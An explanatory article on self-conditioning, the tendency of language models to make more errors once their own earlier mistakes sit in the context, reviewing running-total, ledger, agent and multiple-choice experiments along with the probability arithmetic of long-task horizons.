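# How a language model's own earlier mistakes and repetitions affect what it writes next

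## What does it mean for a model to condition on its own mistakes?

Self-conditioning is an effect in which a large language model's own earlier errors, still present in the text it is working from, make new errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) described the effect under this name in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, while measuring how many simple steps in a row a model can carry out. It matters most on long tasks, where nearly every step starts from something the model wrote earlier. Repetition loops, in which a model writes the same sentence over and over, are a related effect.

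### From tokens to a chat history

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program that runs it then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The loop ends at a special stop token or at a length limit. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

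P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A language model predicts each token given the tokens before it. From the second token of an answer onwards, those earlier tokens include the model's own output. No step in this procedure labels a token as right or wrong, or goes back to delete one, so a wrong digit enters the next computation in the same way a correct digit would.

A model's context is all the text it reads when it produces its next token. In a chat, this includes the opening instructions, the user's messages and the model's answers so far, and the output of any tools the model has used. A turn is one message and the answer to it. After each turn, the chat program supplies the history again with that turn added, but the model doesn't change.

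Sinha and colleagues built a task in which a model keeps a running total. The context opens with a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, and a few worked examples. At each turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the total and reply with the new total. After 50 turns the context also contains 50 words from the user and 50 totals from the model. The easy way to get the 51st total is to add one number to the 50th, which works only if the 50th is right.

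A thinking model is trained to write long reasoning before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that reach a correct result). This kind of intermediate reasoning is called chain of thought, and ordinary models will also write it on request. When Sinha and colleagues tested thinking models, they removed the reasoning in earlier turns from the history.

The underlying worry has an older name, exposure bias. Developers first train a language model to predict each token of human text from the true tokens before it, but when the model generates text, it predicts from its own earlier tokens. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that this mismatch can lead to errors that accumulate quickly. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the mismatch in *Sequence Level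 Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The intuition is that one odd token makes the context a little unlike anything in training, which makes another odd token more likely. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, calculated bounds on how fast errors accumulate. If ε is the average error per token on human text, the total error over T tokens lies between Tε, when mistakes don't lead to further mistakes, and T²ε in the worst case. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they measured growth close to the quadratic bound. An earlier paper, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), had reported negative results and questioned whether the problem was serious. Exposure bias is a claim that the cause lies in training, whereas self-conditioning is an effect that can be measured in a finished model whatever its cause.

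### Three reasons why long tasks fail

A model that almost always gets the first total right may well have a wrong total by turn 100. This can happen in three quite different ways.

The simplest explanation for why longer conversations are more likely to contain a mistake is a constant error rate. If the model makes a mistake on one turn in a hundred, a mistake is no more likely on turn 100 than on turn 1, but by turn 100 the model has had a hundred chances to make one.

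Long-context degradation is a loss of accuracy caused by the length of the context, regardless of its content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses of 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew longer, across five models and tasks in mathematics, question answering and coding. The models could retrieve every relevant fact, and the inputs stayed within the models' official length limits. Performance dropped similarly when the evidence came right before the question. In the running-total example, this would make turn 100 harder than turn 1 even if all 99 earlier totals were correct.

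With self-conditioning, a model's error rate on the next addition depends on whether its earlier totals are right. A history full of wrong totals would then lead to a different error rate than an equally long history full of correct ones.

The three can operate together, and an ordinary run of the task mixes them because a longer history usually contains more mistakes. Separating them takes an experiment. Because a chat history is only text, a researcher can change how many of the old answers are wrong while keeping the history's length fixed, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running total.

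### The constant-rate baseline

To tell whether anything beyond a constant error rate is at work, one needs to know what a constant error rate would produce. Let p be the chance that the model carries out one step correctly. Assume that p is the same at every step, that the steps are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. A task of t steps then succeeds only if every step does:

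P(success after t steps) = p × p × … × p = p^t

Horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level s, usually 50%. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5 this is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For p = 0.999 it is about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point per step has made the feasible task ten times longer. The chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake goes from 37% to 90%.

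When p is close to 1, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. At p = 0.99, the success rate stays above 80% only up to about 22 steps.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions for a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", because p^t approaches zero as t grows. Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains in p, which look like diminishing returns on a short test, produce very large gains in H. Both arguments assume that p is constant, though Sinha and colleagues do so only for illustration.

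### Turn accuracy and task accuracy

Checking whether p really is constant requires some care about what counts as a mistake. Here is an invented run of five turns:

| Turn | Word and value | Correct total | Model's answer | Is this update correct? | No mistake so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alone, 46 | 46 | 46 | yes | yes |
| 2 | adult, 84 | 130 | 130 | yes | yes |
| 3 | fault, −19 | 111 | 101 | **no** | no |
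| 4 | brain, −45 | 66 | 56 | yes | no |
| 5 | blind, 68 | 134 | 124 | yes | no |

The model makes one mistake, at turn 3. Its answers at turns 4 and 5 are also wrong, but the arithmetic in those turns is correct (101 − 45 = 56 and 56 + 68 = 124). These are carried errors, answers that are wrong only because they build on an earlier wrong answer.

Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the update at a given turn is correct, whatever the state before it. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to and including that turn. For example, five runs of five turns might each contain one mistake, at turn 1 in the first run, turn 2 in the second, and so on. Turn accuracy is then 80% at every turn, while task accuracy falls by 20 percentage points a turn, from 80% to zero. The model has not become worse at adding during these runs, though someone looking only at task accuracy might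 think it had.

Turn accuracy is the better measure for studying self-conditioning, but taken literally, its definition counts a repaired total as a wrong update. If the model had gone back over the dictionary at turn 4 and written the true total, 66, the change from 101 would have been −35 instead of the expected −45.

Task accuracy cannot detect self-conditioning between turns, which is a more basic problem. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns while every total in its history is right, and on 5% of turns once any of them is wrong. This model self-conditions strongly, but its task accuracy after t turns is exactly 0.99^t, with a 50% horizon of 69 turns. This is because a run stops counting as correct at its first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes to condition on. Turn accuracy does show the effect, falling from 99% at turn 1 to about 96.5% at turn 100, by which time about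 63% of runs contain a mistake.

### What success curves can and cannot show

Several researchers have compared the constant-rate formula with real results. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested it on long addition, using one kind of carry, the "close carry", which occurs in about a fifth of columns. The researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries a model got right before its first carry error. A coin-flip model with a fixed error rate matched the counts for some language models but not others. Even a perfect match would not show what happens after the first error, because the counts stop there.

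Other results fall below the baseline. For the model Qwen3 30B, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 75.8% success on short tasks, which predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on tasks about four times as long. The observed figure was 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to the tendency of an agent (a model that acts through tools) to persist in an error once it has made one. This can't fully explain the gap, because the formula already counts the whole task as failed when any part fails, so persisting after that failure can't lower the success rate further. The gap might come from small mistakes that the agent got past but that stayed in its context, from longer contexts, or from harder steps.

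In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a curve of the form p^t was the best fit in 28 of 36 cases across nine models and four families of tasks, yet accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. So a good fit to p^t doesn't guarantee that p is constant. Part of the fall could still come from errors carried over from earlier steps, if the scoring compared each answer with the true value rather than with the model's previous state. The paper's numbers also warrant caution, because it projects 42% success at eight steps from an average step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

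Even a clear rise in the error rate doesn't show what caused it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B process a ledger for 400 steps, with its own answers fed back into its history. Serval scored each part of each answer separately, because constant and rising error rates can produce the same falling success curve. Errors in flagging records that had appeared before rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. But the late errors were missed repeats of much earlier records and false alarms on new ones, and the design doesn't separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the context length or the number of records to remember.

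The most prominent data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that measures each task by the time a human needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant failure rate per human-minute fits these data well. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. A constant failure rate also implies that the task length an agent can complete 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length it can complete 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was about 0.25 (15 minutes against 59).

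Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change over time, and the fitted rate declined for every model. Taken at face value, this means agents become more reliable as a task goes on, which is the opposite of what self-conditioning would lead us to expect.

But the decline may come from mixing tasks of different difficulty, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to the first paper. If half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%, agents complete 63% of the ten-minute tasks. A constant overall failure rate would then predict 39% at twenty minutes, but agents complete 47%, because most of the successes at that length come from the easy half. The overall failure rate declines even though the rate within each task is constant.

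In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves the stronger result that curves of the shapes fitted to METR's data can never rule out an error rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Using them, Zhao found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a declining rate, and for the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the evidence favoured a rising one. That second finding depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in the newer release it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. It could also arise simply because a task that takes a human twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent. To address this, Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths and inserting errors on purpose.

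## Do a model's own errors make its next answers worse?

Sinha and colleagues, in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, had already done much of what Zhao proposes, on a task far simpler than METR's. They gave models the running-total task over many turns and also deliberately put wrong answers into the history. Among models that answer without reasoning first, the more wrong totals the history contained, the more often a model got the next addition wrong. It is less clear how large the effect is and how far it applies to other tasks.

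### A task that needs no planning

The experiment grew out of an argument about why models fail on long problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues had argued that thinking models only appear to reason, because they eventually fail as a task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models in those tests follow the correct plan for many steps before failing, so they must have it. The failures might then come from execution, which means carrying out the steps of a given plan.

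The running-total task tests only execution. The dictionary gives the model all the knowledge it needs, and the word the user names at each turn gives it the plan by determining which number comes next.

For each run, the researchers drew new numbers for the 100 words, then drew a random sequence of those words, allowing repeats. They chose the wide range of −99 to 99 so that a model with a wrong total would rarely return to the right one by chance. They instructed the models to reply with only the total, so non-thinking models could not work out the sum in writing.

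The main tests covered seven models from two openly available families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers did the same 100 runs with each of these models, but only 20 to 50 with much larger models because of cost.

All but the two smallest models got the first total right almost every time, but task accuracy then fell quickly. Even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate, an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would bring task accuracy down to 50% after 15 turns, since 0.955¹⁵ is roughly 0.5.

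The first turn, where accuracy was near perfect, is easier than later turns because the total starts at zero. The correct first answer is the number beside the word, so a model doesn't have to combine a lookup with an addition until turn 2. Sinha and colleagues' separate tests of the parts of the task are more informative. When the models only looked up words, or only added two random numbers at each turn, their accuracy stayed near perfect even over many turns. When they kept a running total but received each number directly instead of a word, they did much better than on the full task, though their accuracy still declined slowly. So the models could look up and add, but they had trouble keeping a total up to date, and more trouble when they had to look things up at the same time.

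Serval's ledger study supports the same conclusion. Each answer in the ledger had to include, among other fields, a count of the records so far, and Qwen3-8B made no mistake on that count in 8,000 steps. Serval considers this consistent with the running-total result, because the count only goes up by one each time, while the running total needs a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn.

Some of the errors in the running-total task were format failures. Qwen3-8B often wrote out a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", instead of just the total, and the researchers counted this as a mistake. They reported format failures of around 0.1 for the other models and concluded that these were not the main problem. However, they define this figure as a share of runs in the text and as a share of errors in the graph's caption. The difference matters because a model with a 15-turn horizon has only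 about a 5% chance of making any kind of mistake on each turn until it makes its first.

### Rewriting the history

Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the error rate was not constant. That left long-context degradation and self-conditioning to tell apart.

Checking whether errors tend to follow errors is not enough to show that one causes the next, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns in half of its runs and on 9% in the other half, and no error influences later turns. Pooling the runs would give an error rate of 8.2% on turns right after an error and 4.8% on turns right after a correct answer. The rate is higher after an error only because those turns come mostly from the hard runs.

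Much of the evidence from longer, more realistic tasks doesn't show whether early errors caused later ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give the example of HORIZON, a study in which a language model read more than 3,100 finished agent runs and sorted the failures into seven categories, including "History Error Accumulation". A judge that reads a finished transcript can see that early errors came before later ones, but not whether the later ones would have happened anyway. The length of a run is no better as a guide, because a run may be long as a result of its errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

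Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem by writing the history themselves. They built the first 99 turns of a conversation, with the dictionary, the user's words and a total after each word. They chose what share of those totals to make wrong (the induced error rate). Then they gave the model the next word and checked its answer at turn 100. They repeated this with other induced error rates and compared the results.

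The experimenters chose how many of the old totals were wrong, regardless of how difficult the dictionary or the sequence of words was, and they kept the number of turns the same. If accuracy at turn 100 still depends on the induced error rate, the difference must come from the old answers, not from hard runs containing more errors.

The control was a healed history, with no induced errors. Even then, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Sinha and colleagues attribute this gap to the length of the context, but part of it may come from the sums getting harder. Turn 1 needs no addition, whereas by turn 100 the total is typically several hundred above or below zero. This doesn't affect comparisons between histories at turn 100, because the correct total is equally large in all of them.

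As the induced error rate rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. The researchers show this decline in graphs without giving percentages in the text, so its direction is clearer than its size. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, show the effect most clearly. With an error-free history they were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on showed no such decline.

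Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that the paper doesn't report that the histories were exactly the same length. A wrong total can have more digits than the right one and so use more tokens. But a few extra tokens can hardly explain a drop in accuracy in models that handled a hundred correct turns almost perfectly.

### How errors feed back over a long run

The injection test measures the effect of a given history on one answer. In an ordinary run, that answer then becomes part of the history for the next one. An invented model with round numbers, not fitted to any data, gives an idea of what this feedback can do. Suppose that the chance of a wrong update at each turn is

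error chance = 1% + b × (share of earlier turns with a wrong update)

The 1% is the error rate with a clean history, and b is the strength of self-conditioning. With b = 0.5, a history in which 10% of the updates were wrong would raise the error chance from 1% to 6%. The injection test measures how steeply the error rate at turn 100 rises with the induced error rate, which is close to b.

Over a very long run, the share of wrong turns settles at the level where the error chance equals the share itself. If x is that share, then x = 0.01 + bx, and therefore

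x = 0.01 / (1 − b)

This gives 2% for b = 0.5 and 10% for b = 0.9. If b were 1 or more, the share would keep rising until it reached 100%.

The share takes a long time to get there, because it is an average over all earlier turns and each new turn moves it only slightly. If m is the expected share after t turns, the expected share after the next turn is

m + (0.01 − (1 − b) × m) / (t + 1)

Starting from 1% after the first turn, this formula gives the following values:

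| b | Share wrong by turn 100 | Share wrong by turn 1,000 | Long-run share | Chance of 100 flawless turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 5.3% | 10% | 37% |

With b = 0.9, only about 4% of the turns are wrong by turn 100, though the long-run share is 10%. A test that stops at 100 turns would miss most of the rise in errors. Sinha and colleagues found that some models that did very well over 100 turns lost accuracy steadily when the runs continued. They interpret this as self-conditioning emerging later, but these were ordinary runs, so the longer context could also have caused it.

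Runs also vary widely around the averages in the table. With b = 0.9, a run that begins with a mistake has a 91% chance of another at turn 2, because its history is 100% wrong. By turn 100, an average of 69% of its turns are wrong, compared with 3.4% for runs that begin with a correct answer. About one run in a hundred would start with a mistake, so the turn accuracy measured in a sample of 100 runs could depend noticeably on whether the sample included none of these runs or two. Real models may not respond to the share of wrong turns in this way. They might react more to recent errors, or to the number of errors rather than their share.

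The last column of the table is the same in every row, because self-conditioning can't cause a run's first mistake. The chance of 100 flawless turns is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, whatever the value of b.

For the same reason, removing self-conditioning entirely would not change Qwen3-32B's horizon length on this task, where its task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. The short horizon must come from the model's error rate on clean histories, including any loss from longer contexts or larger totals. Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake. In work where people can tolerate or undo mistakes, it affects how many repairs they have to make after that. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of task accuracy doesn't account for self-correction.

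### What counts as a wrong answer

The researchers describe using artificial answers in the same format with a chosen error rate, but they don't specify how they put a wrong total into a history. The table below shows two possible ways, using the words and numbers from the earlier invented run. In both, the total at turn 3 is 171 instead of 111.

| Turn | Word and value | Correct total | Only turn 3 changed | Later totals follow the error |
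|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alone, 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | adult, 84 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | fault, −19 | 111 | **171** | **171** |
| 4 | brain, −45 | 66 | 66 | **126** |
| 5 | blind, 68 | 134 | 134 | **194** |

If only turn 3 changes, the history has one wrong total but two wrong updates, because the update from 171 back to 66 is also wrong. If the later totals continue from the wrong total, the history has three wrong totals and one wrong update.

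Natural histories look like the last column. A model that makes a single mistake at turn 15 and then adds correctly will have 85 wrong totals among its first 99, but only one wrong update. If the researchers changed totals one at a time, a history with half its totals wrong would have about three quarters of its updates wrong, making it far more erratic than anything a fairly accurate model produces. A steep drop in accuracy at high induced error rates would then be weak evidence about ordinary runs, for which the slope near an induced error rate of zero matters.

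The result also depends on how the researchers scored the answer at turn 100. Suppose a model adds perfectly but starts from the last total in its history. If the researchers compared its answer with the true total, they would count it as wrong whenever the 99th total was wrong. With half the totals changed at random, the model would score 50%, and the decline would come entirely from carried errors, without any self-conditioning.

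Turn accuracy as Sinha and colleagues define it avoids this, but it counts a correct 100th total as a mistake if the 99th was wrong. Such a repair can't happen with a healed history, so this scoring would make self-conditioning look stronger than it is.

The problem is probably small for models that answer directly. Even the largest non-thinking models in the paper couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one reply without written reasoning, so they couldn't have added a hundred from scratch.

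The paper reports that the thinking models kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong, and that their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. These findings are hard to reconcile. A model that doesn't use the earlier totals has to add up all hundred numbers again. Thinking models can do sums that long, but the correct result is the true total, which the definition counts as a wrong update. Perhaps the models did start from the last total, or perhaps the scoring accepted the true total. If the researchers accepted only the true total, part of the decline in the non-thinking models would be error carried over from earlier totals.

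Keeping the 99th total correct in every rewritten history, and putting errors only in earlier totals, would remove the ambiguity. A correct update would then always give the true total, so both ways of scoring would agree.

### Natural errors and other tasks

The wrong totals were artificial, however the researchers built them. A model's natural mistakes may be less obvious, such as a total that is off by ten, or may repeatedly involve the same word. A history full of arbitrary numbers might affect a model more than its own mistakes would, perhaps because the answers no longer look like sums.

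Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed an experiment to check this but had not run it when they published. They would stop an agent partway through a task and let it continue from the same point with different versions of its history. One version would keep its natural errors and another would correct them. Others would contain real errors from a different model, or invented ones like those in the running-total test. If the drops in success from invented and natural errors were within five percentage points of each other, this would support using invented errors as a stand-in. However, they estimate that the experiment as planned could only detect differences of about eight to ten points or more.

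Such a test is harder to run with agents than with the running-total task, where the experimenter only has to rewrite the text. An agent also changes things outside its context, such as files and databases, and the experimenter has to restore these exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this can fail unnoticed. Their saved copies of 24 test situations seemed identical to the originals, but when tools failed at random 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 went differently from the original run because the copies had left out the state of the random number generator.

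No other team appears to have repeated the running-total experiment. Serval's study is the closest follow-up on the same family of models, and it includes a small injection test. At around step 100 of the ledger, Serval replaced the count in the model's latest answer with one that was 10 too high. Between 16 and 20 steps later, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs, because the model had kept the wrong value and still added one each time. This shows that an error in the history can persist without causing further errors. It doesn't contradict the running-total result, because the test involved a single wrong answer among about a hundred and an update that the model almost never gets wrong.

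Serval also checked whether the model mishandled repeated records more often late in the run, even when none of its answers so far had contained an error. It failed in 3 of 2,682 such steps before step 200 and 5 of 385 after it, and a second machine gave similar numbers. Self-conditioning can't have caused this rise. The evidence is weak, because each machine had only five late errors and Serval chose the analysis after seeing the data, but it is a reason not to attribute every rising error rate to earlier mistakes.

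Wrong answers in the history also affect models on harder questions. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve each problem with and without wrong answers in their earlier turns, over 50 attempts per problem. If the wrong answers lowered accuracy evenly, the problems would keep the same order from easiest to hardest, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results would be 1. A correlation of 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. For Gemma 2 9B, on 50 difficult science questions, the correlation was 0.30 after two wrong answers, 0.07 after five and −0.01 after ten. So with enough wrong answers in the context, how often the model solved a problem without them no longer predicted how often it would solve it with them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, on spatial reasoning problems with two wrong answers, the correlation was 0.73. These figures don't measure how much accuracy fell,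 and a correlation can also drop because a model starts failing nearly every problem.

In the running-total task, healing the history also repairs the task's state, because the last total in the history is the only record of it. But an agent's history can be corrected while the mistake remains in the world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

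In the main experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers saved 319 situations in which an agent had just entered something wrong. They had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continue from there and measured how many of the next two or three unfinished squares ended up correct. With the history unchanged, 50% did. This fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. When they added a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, 66% of the squares ended up correct, compared with 51% with a neutral note of the same length.

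One possible reason is that the rewritten history made the square look finished, so the new model left the wrong entry in place. The experiment can't show that the falsehood alone caused the harm, because the note and the rewritten entry also differed in who seemed to have written them, where they appeared in the history and whether the wrong value remained visible. Runs also used up all their steps more often with the rewritten history (80%) than with the note (60%).

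A second experiment kept the history fixed and varied the state of the database. After an agent wrote to the database, the researchers either left the change in place or secretly undid it, then showed the next model a message reporting either success or failure. When the change had been undone, reporting success instead of failure lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change was still in place, reporting success raised the share from 38% to 49%.

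## What carries over: a wrong value, the same mistake, or a higher error rate?

When a wrong entry stays in an agent's grid, later work that depends on it can fail even if the agent makes no new mistake. We therefore can't tell from lower accuracy alone whether the agent is using a wrong value, repeating the same mistake, or making more mistakes in general.

In the invented five-turn run of the running-total task, the model added −29 instead of −19 for the word "fault" at turn 3, and its next two totals were carried errors. If "fault" came up again at turn 20 and the model added −29 again because the earlier exchange was still in its context, that would be a copied error. If the model instead got a different word wrong at turn 20, by some other amount, and would have been less likely to do so after a correct turn 3, the early mistake would have raised its error rate more generally.

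Copied errors and unrelated new errors both count as self-conditioning, because the model makes a fresh mistake. Carried errors don't. Which of these an experiment can detect depends on what the researchers count:

| What the researchers count | Carried errors | Copied errors | Other new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ from the true value | yes | yes | yes |
| Updates that are wrong given the previous answer | no | yes | yes |
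| Wrong answers identical to an earlier wrong answer | rarely | yes | only by chance |
| Errors up to the first one in each run | no | no | no |

### A wrong count in the ledger

Serval's ledger study gives a nearly pure example of carried errors. Each answer contained a running count of records, the record's code in capital letters, the sum of two numbers and a random string. The model never miscounted in ordinary runs, but after Serval raised the count by 10 in one answer, it continued from the wrong value in all 20 runs. After 99, 100, 111, for example, it wrote 112, although the counts before 111 implied that the next should be 102.

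Serval also ran the same 20 sequences with a short reminder of the true count before each later message. All 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps, and at least half did so within one. So the model used a correct value when given one, but didn't work one out from its older answers. The experiment doesn't show how the model produces the next count. It may treat its last answer as authoritative, apply a rule of adding one, or continue a pattern. The task also required it to carry the previous value forward.

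In a harder version, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, and the model's count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. A single reminder after the first wrong count had no visible effect in 5 of those 15 runs, and the model continued from its own wrong number.

A model that carries an error forward can look far more error-prone than it is. In full-length runs with the irrelevant text, the count was wrong in 5,072 of 8,000 answers (63%) on one machine. But the chance of a first counting error was only about 0.7% per step, and the median first error came at step 114 of 400. If the model missed one increment at that step and never corrected the count, about 72% of the answers in the run would be wrong.

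### Why first errors can't show self-conditioning

Serval's main measure avoids this inflation by counting each run only until its first error of a given kind. Serval found the late rise in errors on repeated records using this measure. But like task accuracy, the measure leaves out everything that happens after the first error.

Errors in other parts of the answer could still have contributed, because the calculation keeps runs that contain, for example, a wrong sum. Serval's separate check on completely error-free histories was useful for this reason.

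When Serval counted all errors on repeated records, the error rate on one machine was 8.9 times as high after step 200 as before it, compared with about 6 times when it counted only first errors. Self-conditioning would produce a gap in this direction. But the 95% interval for the larger figure is 5.2 to 22, which includes 6, and runs that fail once may fail again because they are harder.

### Copied answers in multiple-choice tests

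*Pigeonholing* looks for copied errors directly. The title is the paper's term for a model's answers narrowing towards those already in its context. In the basic set-up, the user asks a question and the model's turn contains a wrong answer. The researchers repeat this exchange N times, then have the user ask the same question again without ever saying that the earlier answers were wrong.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers picked each injected answer at random from the wrong options. They tested three small open models on six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge and social reasoning, injecting one, two, three or five wrong answers. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy fell by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, after one wrong answer and by 24% to 62% after five. The decline was almost steady as the number of wrong answers grew. Each extra exchange also makes the context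 longer, but the added length of a few short turns is unlikely to reduce accuracy this much on its own.

These falls don't show whether the models copied the injected answer or just became worse at the questions. To find out, the researchers took seven open models and 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. They counted how many of the models' wrong answers were identical to the injected one:

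| Model | 2 earlier wrong answers | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 65% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 90% | 94% |

The paper's text puts the share of repeated mistakes above 75%, but this holds for all seven models only after ten wrong answers. After two, it holds only for Qwen3 4B.

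The right baseline for comparison is one third. Each question has three wrong options, so a third of the model's wrong answers would match the injected one by chance even if it had no influence. This holds even if a model strongly prefers one wrong option, because the researchers chose the injected one at random. The calculation assumes that the same wrong answer appears in every earlier turn, as in the paper's template.

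A rough calculation separates copying from coincidence. Let k be the share of wrong answers that are copies, and suppose that a third of the remaining wrong answers match by chance. Then

share identical = k + (1 − k) / 3

For Gemma 2 2B, this gives a k of about 18% after two wrong answers and 91% after five. For Llama 3.1 8B, k rises only from 46% to 58%. Copying therefore increases much faster in Gemma than in Llama as wrong answers accumulate.

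The researchers also measured how varied the answers were, using 50 of the questions and 50 attempts at each. Their measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers that choose option i. Entropy is 2 if a model picks all four options equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one.

| Model | No earlier answers | 2 wrong | 5 wrong | 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.892 | 0.645 | 0.141 | 0.003 |
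| Gemma 2 9B | 0.864 | 0.457 | 0.196 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.642 | 0.178 | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.582 | 0.093 | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.302 | 0.756 | 0.377 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.159 | 0.997 | 0.680 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.783 | 0.149 | 0.072 | 0.017 |

A 69–31 split between two options has an entropy of about 0.89, and a 98–2 split has an entropy of about 0.14. Gemma 2 2B's average entropy was between these two values after five wrong answers. A drop in entropy shows only that the answers became more uniform, not that the model is copying mistakes, since entropy also fell when the earlier answers were correct.

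Accuracy below the level of guessing is stronger evidence. After three wrong answers, Gemma 2 2B got 3.5% of the science questions right, while Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3 4B each got about 17%. Unless many of the answers were unreadable, a general loss of ability can't explain these scores, because a model that had lost all ability to answer the questions would still get about 25% right by guessing. Something must have steered the models away from the correct option, probably the injected answer.

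Wrong earlier answers also lowered the accuracy of three proprietary models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by an average of 37% on 43 spatial reasoning problems. In this test, the researchers usually injected the model's own most common mistake. A repeat of that mistake would be weaker evidence of copying, because the model often makes it even with no earlier answer in the context.

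Because the final question is always the same as the earlier ones, these experiments can't show whether a wrong answer to one question makes a model worse at another.

### Similar attempts in the Game of 24

A model can also produce an attempt similar to a failed one without repeating its answer. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Contextual Drag*, using 11 models trained to reason at length and eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They define contextual drag as the tendency of failed attempts in the context to lead a model to similar errors. They measured it against clean-slate accuracy, which is accuracy on the same problem with no earlier attempt in the context.

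To get plausible failed attempts, the researchers ran the open models without drafts on each set of problems and picked the three most accurate. They used wrong solutions from these three as the drafts, after removing the hidden reasoning. A draft could therefore come from a different model than the one being tested. They kept only problems on which the three models had given at least two correct and two incorrect solutions, so the results apply to problems that good models sometimes get wrong. This selection left 653 of 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles, but only 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

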